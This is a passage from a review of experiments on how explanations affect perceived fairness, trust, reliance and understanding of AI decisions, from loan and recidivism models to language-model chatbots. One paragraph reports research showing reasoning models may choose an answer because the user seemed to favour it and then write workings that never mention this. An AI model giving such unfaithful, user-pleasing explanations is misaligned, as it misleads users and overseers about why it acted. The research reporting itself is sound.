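Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, varied the amount of information instead of its style. They told 397 people about someone whose home loan application a company had refused. Each group got everything the previous group got, plus something more:

| Information given | Informational fairness (1–5) | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Wanted more information |
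|---|---|---|---|
| The loan was refused | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Plus the factors and the applicant's details | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Plus a ranking of the factors by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Plus three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

Informational fairness was about 0.9 standard deviations higher in the last group than in the first, and trustworthiness was about 0.5 higher. Listing the factors without ranking them made no significant difference to either. The difference between the first and last groups is a little hard to interpret, because only the groups that got extra information were told that a computer had made the decision, and that alone may affect people's opinions.

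The rise in informational fairness, like a rise in perceived transparency, mainly shows that people noticed the information and found it adequate. Schoeffer and colleagues did not ask whether the refusal was fair or establish how fair the system actually was. A discriminatory lender could probably get the same improvement.

More information also gave people more to object to. The system ranked gender last of its 11 factors, but one participant who saw the full explanation thought it unfair to use gender at all and wanted to know how much it had counted. This may be why more information was linked to slightly lower trust once the researchers accounted for how well informed people felt.

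Their earlier pilot study, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), did measure how fair people found the procedure. Among its 58 participants, adding the ranking and counterfactuals to the list of factors raised perceived informational fairness from 2.79 to 3.92, but perceived procedural fairness only from 3.28 to 3.91. The increase in procedural fairness was no longer clearly significant after the researchers controlled for gender. With about 20 people in each group, the pilot is too small to establish the size of either effect.

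Explanations are only one way to make a process seem fairer. In an experiment reported in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 people judge a loan procedure with different combinations of explanations, human oversight and the right to contest a decision. Explanations raised perceived informational fairness and the right to contest raised perceived procedural fairness, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either. Both kinds of fairness contributed to people's overall judgement.

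The effect of contesting makes sense because Colquitt's items on procedural fairness cover whether people could express their views and appeal the outcome. Binns and colleagues left out the item about expressing views because their participants found it hard to apply to an imaginary computer decision. Experiments that drop such items can miss a large part of what makes a procedure seem fair. A lender whose customers consider its process unfair may gain more from a good appeals procedure than from a longer letter.

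### How the outcome affects the ratings

Binns's and Schoeffer's loan experiments used only bad outcomes, on the reasonable assumption that people mostly want explanations when they have been turned down. The results may not apply to good ones, since people tend to think a decision is fairer when they like the outcome.

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared the same four styles of explanation and a fifth, a certificate based on an audit of the system. Explanations generally helped people understand the decision, but their fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation. Similarly, online learners in Kizilcec's study trusted the grading system less after a disappointing grade.

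An experimenter therefore has to keep outcomes the same in every group. Suppose a bank introduces a new explanation in the same month that it starts approving more loans. Its customers may rate its decisions as fairer even if nobody reads the explanation.

People sometimes consider a bad outcome fair, though. Binns's interviewees accepted some refusals when they thought the applicant was responsible, for example because he already had unpaid debts. They objected more when the decision depended on something outside the person's control, such as gender or place of birth. An explanation can affect this judgement by showing which kind of reason the system used.

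### Noticing a biased model

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether people could tell a biased system from a corrected one. They used records of criminal defendants in Florida to train two models that predicted whether someone would reoffend. Race had a weight of 0.177 in the first model, which disadvantaged Black defendants. They adjusted the records before training the second model, which reduced the weight to −0.036 (0 would mean race had no effect). Both models were right about 67% of the time.

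Each of 160 online workers saw predictions about six defendants and rated the fairness of each prediction on a scale from 1 to 7. All the predictions a worker saw came from the same model and had the same style of explanation. For two of the six defendants, changing the defendant's race would have changed the biased model's prediction.

People rated the corrected model as fairer than the biased one, and rated the two predictions that depended on race as less fair than the others. They noticed the difference between cases better with explanations of a single prediction than with explanations of the whole model. Counterfactuals seemed to work best, unsurprisingly, since they explicitly showed that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been white.

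This only worked for people who objected to the use of race. About a third of participants considered using race fair or had no strong view, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair than the corrected one. The advantage of counterfactuals also appeared only after Dodge and colleagues accounted for people's prior views. In the simpler analysis, it was far from significant (p = 0.66), so this result needs replication.

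Counterfactuals have a practical weakness as well. Changing a defendant's race changed the model's prediction only in cases that were almost impossible to classify. The researchers found 23 such defendants, compared with 992 whose predictions would have stayed the same, and deliberately showed the 23 more often. Someone who read counterfactuals for six defendants picked at random would have about a 13% chance of seeing at least one of the 23. Feature attributions would have shown for every defendant that the model used race.

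No group saw predictions without explanations, so the experiment compares explanations with one another and can't show how much they help overall.

### Whether noticing bias leads to better decisions

People who notice that an AI system is biased can reject its advice, but they may reject correct advice and accept the mistakes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) studied this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, using a task from recruitment. They asked people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each described a professor or a teacher. An AI system gave its own answer for each, and its mistakes followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three women who were professors as teachers, and three men who were teachers as professors.

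The researchers divided 600 people into three groups. One group saw only the system's answers. The second also saw highlights on words relevant to the job, such as "research", and the third also saw highlights on words linked to gender, such as "husband". The highlights came from two real models that gave the same 14 answers for different reasons.

People who saw the gendered words thought the system was less fair and rejected its answers more often. Their rejection rate was 4.5 percentage points higher than that of the group that saw relevant words, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas article about the experiment. But the extra rejections were no more likely to be correct, and no group was more accurate than the other two.

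Rejecting the system's answers still made errors more evenly spread between men and women. To see how this can happen without any gain in accuracy, suppose someone rejects one answer in each of the four groups of three biographies where the system followed the stereotype:

| | System alone | After four rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Women professors called teachers | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Men professors called teachers | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
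| Women teachers called professors | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Men teachers called professors | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Correct answers | 8 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

Two of the four rejections correct a mistake and two create one, so accuracy stays the same. But the gap between women and men falls from 75 percentage points to 17, both among professors and among teachers.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the decision is for. If a recruiter advertises professorships to everyone classed as a professor, more qualified women will now see the adverts, but one qualified man won't. Someone who could identify the system's mistakes would have narrowed the gap without excluding him.

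The highlights on relevant words had the opposite effect. They made the system look reasonable, and people who saw them made more stereotypical decisions, such as labelling more male teachers as professors. The gap between error rates for men and women grew. Both models gave identical answers, so the explanation that looked fair led to less fair results than the one that looked biased.

### When the bias is less visible

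Lenders often can't legally use gender, but a system can still discriminate by gender through a proxy, which is another feature closely related to it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations reveal this kind of bias too.

Researchers took real loans from a lending website, gave each borrower an invented gender, and trained models that favoured men. Some of the 350 participants saw each applicant's gender in the profile. The others saw a university instead, and several of the universities were women's colleges. Everyone judged ten applicants with the help of a model that predicted that three of the five men but only two of the five women would repay on time. More than half of the participants also saw a feature attribution for each prediction.

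One measure was the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men. For the model alone, this ratio was 0.67 (40% ÷ 60%). Under American anti-discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of a harmful effect on the disadvantaged group.

Explanations made people more likely to say that the model was unfair when profiles included gender, but had no significant effect on this judgement when profiles included universities. In both cases, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who saw only the predictions, so their decisions were less equal. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people justify the model's unfair predictions to themselves. They also cite an earlier experiment in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions even after they had stopped using the system.

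Explanations also made people's decisions more accurate, partly because of how the researchers built the data. To imitate past discrimination, they assigned genders so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. Anyone who approved fewer women would therefore usually score higher for accuracy. A bank that tests its officers against biased records could have the same problem.

After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the model approved women much less often than men. Some participants saw the applicants' universities, and the researchers told some of this group which universities were attended mostly by women. Everyone then judged another ten applicants.

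When people saw no explanations, telling them only about the unequal approval rates changed neither their opinions nor their decisions. Telling them about the universities as well made them more likely to call the model unfair, but did not make their decisions significantly more equal. When people saw explanations, the information about the model's bias led them to approve more women. In the case of the universities, it made people more aware of the bias and their decisions more balanced.

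The feature attributions were probably more useful once people knew what to look for. Someone who knows that a college is for women can see how much it lowered an applicant's score and discount that effect. Without that knowledge, a short red bar beside the college's name looks like ordinary information about education.

Before judging the second set of applicants, all participants had answered questions about fairness and every group had been told about the bias, so practice or the questions might have contributed to the change. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because people who saw no explanations and were told only about the approval rates had the same practice and questions but did not change.

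### When fairness ratings should fall

As with trust, a rise in perceived fairness is a success only if the system deserves it. A good explanation of an unfair system should lower the ratings. Suppose a bank tests two explanations, each on a fair system and on one that penalises women, and gets these invented ratings from 1 to 7:

| | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
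| Fair system | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| System that penalises women | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

Explanation A has the higher average fairness rating but doesn't help people tell which system is fair. Explanation B lowers the average because it helps people recognize the unfair system. A researcher who tested only one system, or reported only the averages, would choose the wrong explanation.

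The experiment by Dodge and colleagues comes closest to this design because it varied the model, but it had no condition without explanations. The experiments on refused loans used a single system or invented cases, so they can't show whether people's fairness ratings became more accurate.

Even a comparison between systems can mislead, because people judge fairness mostly by what they can see. Schoeffer and colleagues found that people rated the model with gendered words as less fair than one that gave the same answers. Those ratings are a sensible judgment of the procedure, but they don't measure the outcomes. A company could exploit this by removing gender from a model but leaving in a proxy for it. The explanations would look better and the fairness ratings might rise, while the company could still refuse the same women.

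People can also mistake a fair system for an unfair one. A system that uses race or gender can treat disadvantaged groups better than one that ignores these features. The same paper cites studies in which people became more willing to accept the use of such features when they learned that it made a model more accurate or made its errors more even across groups. An explanation that lists gender as a factor without describing its effect could lead people to judge the fairer of two systems as less fair.

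### Disagreement about what is fair

The test with two systems assumes that everyone agrees which one is fair. Two recent studies show how difficult that can be.

In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. Many of the participants were recruited through university mailing lists and data science groups. In one question, a model trained only on the first group was 88% accurate, and one trained only on the second was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems: one that was 88% accurate for both groups, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the difference.

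Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models did equally well or when participants had no information about those models. When the separate models differed, participants tended to think it fairer to keep the difference. This is odd, because equal accuracy would have helped one group without making the other worse off. Perhaps participants thought the gap reflected how hard the disease was to detect, and didn't consider what the patients would gain.

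The paper is inconsistent about how the amount of training data affected these opinions. According to the abstract, people were especially willing to accept differences that matched an imbalance in the data, but the introduction describes such differences as less acceptable. Either way, people's judgements depended on what they thought had caused the gap, and an ordinary feature attribution doesn't explain that cause.

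Political views and identity also matter. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,193 people in two experiments, one on hiring and one on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that treated all groups equally, favoured historically privileged groups, or favoured historically marginalised ones. People of all political views approved of equal treatment and disapproved of favouring privileged groups.

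Participants disagreed about algorithms that favour marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals liked these algorithms as much as ones that treated groups equally, while conservatives disliked them as much as discriminatory ones. In bail decisions, racial minorities approved of them and the racial majority did not. Explaining that hiring or bail decisions had historically been unjust did not change people's opinions of these algorithms.

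An honest explanation of a system that prioritises marginalised applicants could therefore raise perceived fairness in one sample and lower it in another. If researchers report only the average, the two effects could cancel out. Researchers can avoid this by asking people beforehand which factors they consider acceptable, as Dodge and colleagues did for race, and reporting results separately for people with different views.

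### How researchers measure perceived fairness now

Many studies still measure perceived fairness with a single question. Tong's participants gave each system one rating from 1 to 7. Goyal's participants rated whether the model was fair across genders, and could also give unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with it. A single question is quick, but someone who answers "unfair" might be objecting to the outcome, the procedure or the lack of an explanation.

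Longer questionnaires mostly adapt items about workplaces. The study of professors and teachers used two items from a later version of Colquitt's procedural scale, on bias and ethical standards, and added one on whether it was fair to use the highlighted words. Several of the original items did not suit an AI system. The group without explanations didn't answer these questions because it hadn't seen any of the system's procedure, so the study can't show whether explanations raised or lowered perceived fairness compared with no explanation.

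Which kind of fairness a study measures matters as much as how many items it uses. In the 2021 pilot, informational fairness correlated at 0.69 with how understandable people found the explanations, but procedural fairness correlated at only 0.23. A study that measures informational fairness and reports that explanations "increase fairness" may therefore have found mainly that people could follow the explanations.

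Rasel and colleagues criticise existing research for relying too heavily on Western participants. They designed a questionnaire in two languages for university students in Bangladesh, with scenarios about ride-hailing, beauty filters, advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. The questions cover harms and how people notice bias, which they must do before they can rate it. The scenarios are more familiar to students than bail or home loans, but answers about a beauty filter may not carry over to decisions that can ruin someone's finances.

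Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, propose combining audits of a system with ratings from the people it affects. They want people to form "well-calibrated" judgements, with higher ratings for systems that deserve them. They also plan to interview people about how they think a system works, since someone who wrongly believes that a lender uses race may call a fair system unfair. This early-stage project has no results yet, but calibrated judgements are a better aim for studies of explanations than higher ratings alone.

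### Explanations and the right to object

Many papers claim that explanations make AI fairer. In *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of XAI*, Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) identified seven typical claims of this kind in 175 papers and set out objections to each. They note that the claims are often unclear about how explanations are supposed to help. They also cite an earlier review of more than 100 publications on the goals of explainable AI, where only some papers gave evidence for their claims.

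"Explanations improve fairness" could mean that applicants feel better informed, that they think the procedure is fair, that officers notice bias, or that officers make more equal decisions. The claim that applicants feel better informed has reasonable support. Evidence for one of these claims can't be used to support another, because in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, explanations helped officers notice one kind of bias but made their decisions less equal.

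A defender of explanations could reply that their main purpose is to let people object. Binns and colleagues treat lenders' legal duty to give reasons as a way to hold decision-makers accountable. An applicant can use a reason without detecting discrimination against a whole group. If the lender refuses her for insufficient bank references and she supplied three, she can point out the mistake. If the lender lists gender as a reason, she can complain that it shouldn't use it.

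This is a good argument for explanations, and low fairness ratings don't count against it. If an applicant reads the reasons, decides they are unjust and appeals, she has used the explanation as intended. But the right to object can't replace other checks. An applicant sees only her own case, so she can't know that the lender approves, say, 60% of men and 40% of women, and she may not realise that her college counted against her because it was a women's college. An auditor can find the gap without explanations by comparing approval rates, and can then use explanations to look for its cause.

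Ratings are also a poor way to find out whether explanations help people object. A lender could test this by giving volunteers copies of refused applications, some with a planted error such as a missing bank reference. Half would get the reasons for each refusal and half would get only the decision. If the reasons help, the first group should contest more of the refusals with an error, but no more of the others.

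## Do the findings hold when a language model explains itself?

The main findings on reliance and understanding seem to hold for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their explanations make people more willing to accept an answer, often even when it is wrong. They also make people feel much better able to predict what a model will do, but barely improve those predictions. Trust ratings go up or down depending on what people see, as they did with older systems. There is less evidence on usability and almost none on perceived fairness.

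### What is different about these explanations

In most of the experiments described so far, a system gave a score or a label, and separate software or a researcher supplied the reasons. A language model writes the answer and the reasons together, in fluent prose. Users can also ask it follow-up questions, which a bar chart doesn't allow. For example, a loan officer can ask a chatbot why occupation counted for so much.

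The text may also give no information about what produced the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that a chatbot's explanation describes why an answer is correct, which isn't necessarily why the model gave it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* that newer "reasoning" models, which write out long workings before they answer, have the same problem. For example, a model might choose an answer because the user seemed to favour it, then write a derivation that never mentions the user's opinion. LIME and Shapley values can misdescribe a model too, but software calculates them from the model's outputs.

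### Reliance on right and wrong answers

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation written by ChatGPT, with three links to sources, or with both.

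| Theta's answer came with | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, as in Bansal's experiments with beer reviews and law school questions. Agreement rose more for right answers, but Kim and colleagues don't report that difference as significant. People rated the quality of the justification at 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier fact-checking experiment with 16 people per group, similarly found that people who read a model's explanations were too confident in their wrong judgements.

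Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points, although 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. But people chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful.

Some of ChatGPT's explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

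If people reacted in the same way to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, adding explanations would raise their accuracy by 0.9 × 11.0 − 0.1 × 4.6 = 9.4 percentage points, and adding links by 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.1 × 10.0 = 6.6 points. On these figures, links help more than explanations only if the chatbot is right less than about 75% of the time. People might react differently to a better chatbot, but the calculation is a reason not to apply results from a 50% accurate system directly to the much stronger models of 2026.

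### Longer explanations and more confidence

Longer explanations can also make people more confident that a model's answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read what a model had written and estimate the chance that its answer was right. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which are all now old.

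The models' internal confidence contained useful information about their reliability that the ordinary explanations did not convey. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

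In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. People were most confident with long explanations, less confident with short ones, and least confident with a bare sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (54%) than with the bare sentence (57%).

Wording helped more than length. People were less confident when an explanation began by admitting uncertainty. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate, but their own answers to the questions were not. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had found the same in 2020 with numerical confidence scores.

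### Seeing a model's workings

Chat services often show users a summary of a reasoning model's workings. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested both full workings and summaries in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Participants judged whether a model's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam were right, earning 25 cents for each correct judgement. They had finished school but couldn't be expected to solve the problems themselves. Half the answers were wrong, and each version had 25 participants.

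| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full workings | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the workings | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the model's full reasoning accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and they made as many correct judgements as people who saw arguments on both sides. These results don't support the study's conclusions that showing the reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

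Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so chance alone would often produce seven-point gaps between rows. Arguments for and against may still be worth testing on a larger sample, though Bansal and colleagues tried something similar when their system was unsure and found no significant gain in accuracy.

### Asking questions before accepting advice

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) found signs that being able to ask questions makes people less critical. They had 306 people judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. One group got no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values and counterfactuals. Two groups got the same explanations from chatbots with fixed menus, and the last group could ask anything of a language model that had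 access to those explanations.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Overall accuracy | 62% | 65% | 63% |

People who could question the language model gave up nearly all their correct answers when the advice contradicted them. They did so significantly more often than people with the dashboard, but not significantly more often than people who used the menu-based chatbots. The language model was explaining a separate loan-scoring model, so the experiment tests the effect of fluent conversation rather than of a model explaining itself.

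An explanation may also make people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. In the experiment with Theta, 71% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question about a right answer without an explanation, compared with 28% when the answer came with one. For wrong answers, the share fell from 65% to 28%.

### Trust in citations and displays of "thinking"

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The result for random citations adds to the evidence from the diet app and the random stroke predictions that reasons can raise trust merely by being present.

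In *Trust Me on This* (2026), naming sources raised trust in answers to factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored sources when the question was subjective. Making sources easier to check can lower trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that matches claims in a model's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less with this interface than with an ordinary one, perhaps because it showed them the model's errors. Again, the change in trust did not bring a matching change in behaviour, as participants did not rely on the answers significantly less.

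A display of "thinking" can have an effect like that of an empty explanation. In Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues' *Watching AI Think* (2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a difficult feeling. For five seconds before the advice appeared, two of the three groups saw a short statement of the chatbot's aims. People who saw a statement promising expert guidance based on reliable knowledge gave the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for "understanding and trust", compared with 61.7 from those who saw no statement. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every group, so the statement gave no real information about how the chatbot had produced its advice.

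Only one of that score's four items is about trust. The other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, so a rise in the score doesn't mean that users understood the chatbot. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and of users' wish to use it again did not rise significantly.

People do notice some bad reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a moral judgement about it and the reasoning behind the judgement, in which the researchers had often planted an error:

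| Reasoning | Reported an error | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 3.2 |
| Missing a step | 39% | 2.9 |
| Contradicts itself | 69% | 2.3 |
| Contains an invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

Park and colleagues stress that people mainly trusted judgements they agreed with, and ratings of trust and agreement correlated at 0.82. But trust also fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or something made up, so people weren't ignoring the reasons. They may have read more carefully than usual because they were first asked whether the reasoning contained an error. They found missing steps the hardest to notice, and Xuan's participants similarly had trouble recognising what an accurate explanation left out.

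In Park and colleagues' experiment, confident wording made people less likely to report errors but did not change their trust ratings. A developer who compared two versions of a chatbot using only trust ratings would miss this effect. The experiment measured trust with one question, although there are now trust questionnaires designed for language models. Every participant also saw some reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning raises trust compared with an answer alone.

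### Feeling able to predict a model

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used counterfactual simulation. They showed 28 people a question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and a model's answer. People then predicted how the model would answer a variation, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

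Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. Two percentage points is very little improvement, particularly next to such a large rise in confidence, though Hong and Roth describe the explanations as helping people predict the model. Chromik and Schuff found the same gap between confidence and accuracy with older systems.

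Hong and Roth also had other language models make the predictions. On average, the explanations improved a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. These tests covered more models and questions than the test with people, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that developers shouldn't use a language model instead of people to test whether an explanation helps users.

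Ratings of how clearly people can see a model's reasoning may be no better a guide. After each problem, Palod's participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. They said yes for 57% of the full workings and 83% of the one-sided arguments. A different model wrote those arguments afterwards, so they could not be a record of how the first model reached its answer. This is close to the missing test of whether false disclosures raise perceived transparency, and the result is discouraging. The workings may have scored lower only because they were long and untidy, but then the ratings would reflect readability more than disclosure.

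A conversation doesn't guarantee better understanding either. He and colleagues compared the three features that people said had most influenced their own loan decisions with the three that most influenced the system's. The group that used the language model matched the system's ranking significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. This is an imperfect test, because someone could understand the system perfectly and still base their own decision on other features.

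### Discussing a chart or heat map

The best evidence that conversation can help comes from a study of people who didn't at first understand an explanation. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 60 people feature attributions, which marked the parts of a picture that had mattered most to systems that identify what is in it. Twenty people then discussed the explanations with a chatbot the researchers had trained for the purpose, 20 discussed them with the ordinary version of the same chatbot, and 20 reread them alone for 15 minutes.

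To test understanding, the researchers used three image classifiers that were right about 84%, 72% and 57% of the time. People saw five pictures that all three had labelled identically, with each classifier's explanation, and had to choose the classifier that would do best on new pictures. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Everyone took the test and rated the explanations before and after the session. These averages combine the four methods of feature attribution in the study:

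| Before → after | Rereading alone | Ordinary chatbot | Trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the best classifier | 45% → 47% | 46% → 54% | 46% → 67% |
| Said they understood the explanations (1–7) | 4.15 → 4.10 | 3.90 → 4.70 | 3.90 → 5.20 |
| Found them useful (1–7) | 5.17 → 5.03 | 5.17 → 5.45 | 5.12 → 5.85 |
| Found them easy to use (1–7) | 4.44 → 4.17 | 4.50 → 5.10 | 4.38 → 5.43 |
| Intended to use them (1–7) | 4.73 → 4.55 | 4.88 → 5.15 | 4.95 → 5.80 |
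| Trusted them (1–7) | 4.05 → 4.08 | 4.14 → 4.44 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

The trained chatbot improved both test scores and ratings, and the amount of change differed significantly between the groups on every measure. The rows on usefulness, ease and intention are the study's measures of acceptance. Many of the questions people asked were basic ones they couldn't answer from a chart, such as what a deep learning model is or what the chart's colours mean.

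The test was favourable, though, because the researchers chose pictures for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations. People could pass by learning what a sensible explanation looks like, without having to predict what any classifier would do. The study also had only five people for each combination of chatbot and attribution method, too few to show which method benefits most from discussion.

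The ratings measured trust in the explanations, not in the classifiers or the chatbot, and the rise wasn't entirely deserved. Three annotators checked 30 of the trained chatbot's replies and judged about one in six factually wrong, compared with more than one in four for the ordinary chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot about a chart because they don't understand it will struggle to notice such mistakes.

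### Ease of use and fairness

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people judged a model's reasoning on mathematical word problems. They found reasoning written with users in mind more useful and easier to use than the standard kind, but they were no better at judging whether it was correct and trusted it no more. The new version was considerably longer, which may have reduced its benefit, but the researchers did not measure cognitive load.

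Conversation also takes time. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people spent an average of 22 minutes without explanations, 34 with the dashboard and 62 with the language model, with almost no difference in accuracy. Some of that time was spent typing questions and waiting for replies, so faster software might reduce it. Ease-of-use ratings in the image study rose after conversation, but the participants were learning about explanations, not working through a set of loan decisions. These results suggest that a chatbot is more suitable for learning how to read explanations than for making the same kind of decision all day.

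Researchers have started to examine whether language models' explanations are themselves fair. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes ways a model might justify decisions differently for different demographic groups, such as by writing shorter, colder or less certain explanations for some of them. This kind of audit measures the text, not how fair people find it. Experiments in which people rate the fairness of decisions explained by a language model seem to be very rare, if any exist.

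This gap matters because language models are good at the polite wording and thorough detail that could raise ratings of interpersonal and informational fairness. A lender could have a model write every refused applicant a warm, detailed letter without changing its lending decisions. The earlier experiments suggest such letters would raise ratings, but they used short, standardised explanations, and applicants might resent a sympathetic letter they know a machine wrote. Some of Cox's participants found the chatbot's emotional statements patronising or fake.

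### Findings that rest on older systems

Some earlier results depend on explanations that software calculated from a model, so they may not apply when a language model explains itself. Dodge's participants could notice that a system used race because the explanation reported which factors the model had used. A language model's written reasons may leave out an applicant's race or gender even when its decision depends on them. Those reasons could then reassure an officer who would have been right to object.

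There is also little basis for applying comparisons between kinds of explanation to language models. Haag's pooled estimates for feature attributions, past cases and counterfactuals come from older decision-support systems. A language model can produce all three in one paragraph, and may invent the past case or get the counterfactual wrong.

How people react outside an experiment is also unclear. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that researchers established the effects of explanations and sources under controlled conditions. Records of real conversations show what people write next, but mostly not what they believe or decide. For example, someone might accept an answer without replying, or close the chat and look it up.

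Most of the models in these experiments were much weaker than those people use in late 2026. Kim's participants sometimes caught wrong answers because the explanations contradicted themselves, and Park's participants were good at spotting contradictions and invented content. If newer models make fewer of these slips when they are wrong, users will have fewer signs of an error. To check an answer, they will depend more on outside sources, which most of Kim's participants never opened.

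## Are the five effects separate from one another?

The five effects overlap heavily when researchers measure them with user ratings. People who say they understand a system usually also say they trust it and are satisfied with it. In some studies the answers are so similar that they may all reflect a single favourable impression. Mental effort is more distinct, and so is anything researchers observe instead of asking about. Some experiments have also changed one rating without clearly changing another, which suggests that the ratings don't all measure the same thing.

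### Similar statements under different names

Some of the overlap comes from the wording of the questionnaires. *Features of Explainability* (2022), a study of how people understand counterfactual and causal explanations, prints Hoffman's satisfaction and trust scales in a version about an app. Several statements closely resemble ones that other researchers use to measure something else:

| Statement | What the score is called |
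|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | Understanding (*Can AI Help Explain AI?*) |
| "From the explanation, I understand how the app works" | Satisfaction (Hoffman) |
| "I understood why the items were recommended to me" | Transparency (recommender studies) |
| "The system behaves in a predictable manner" | Predictability (Schuff and colleagues) |
| "The outputs of the app are very predictable" | Trust (Hoffman) |
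| "I like using the system for decision making" | Trust (Hoffman) |
| Would like to use the system often (shortened) | Usability (System Usability Scale) |
| "The explanation of how the app works has sufficient detail" | Satisfaction (Hoffman) |
| The lender explained its procedures thoroughly (adapted) | Informational fairness (Colquitt) |

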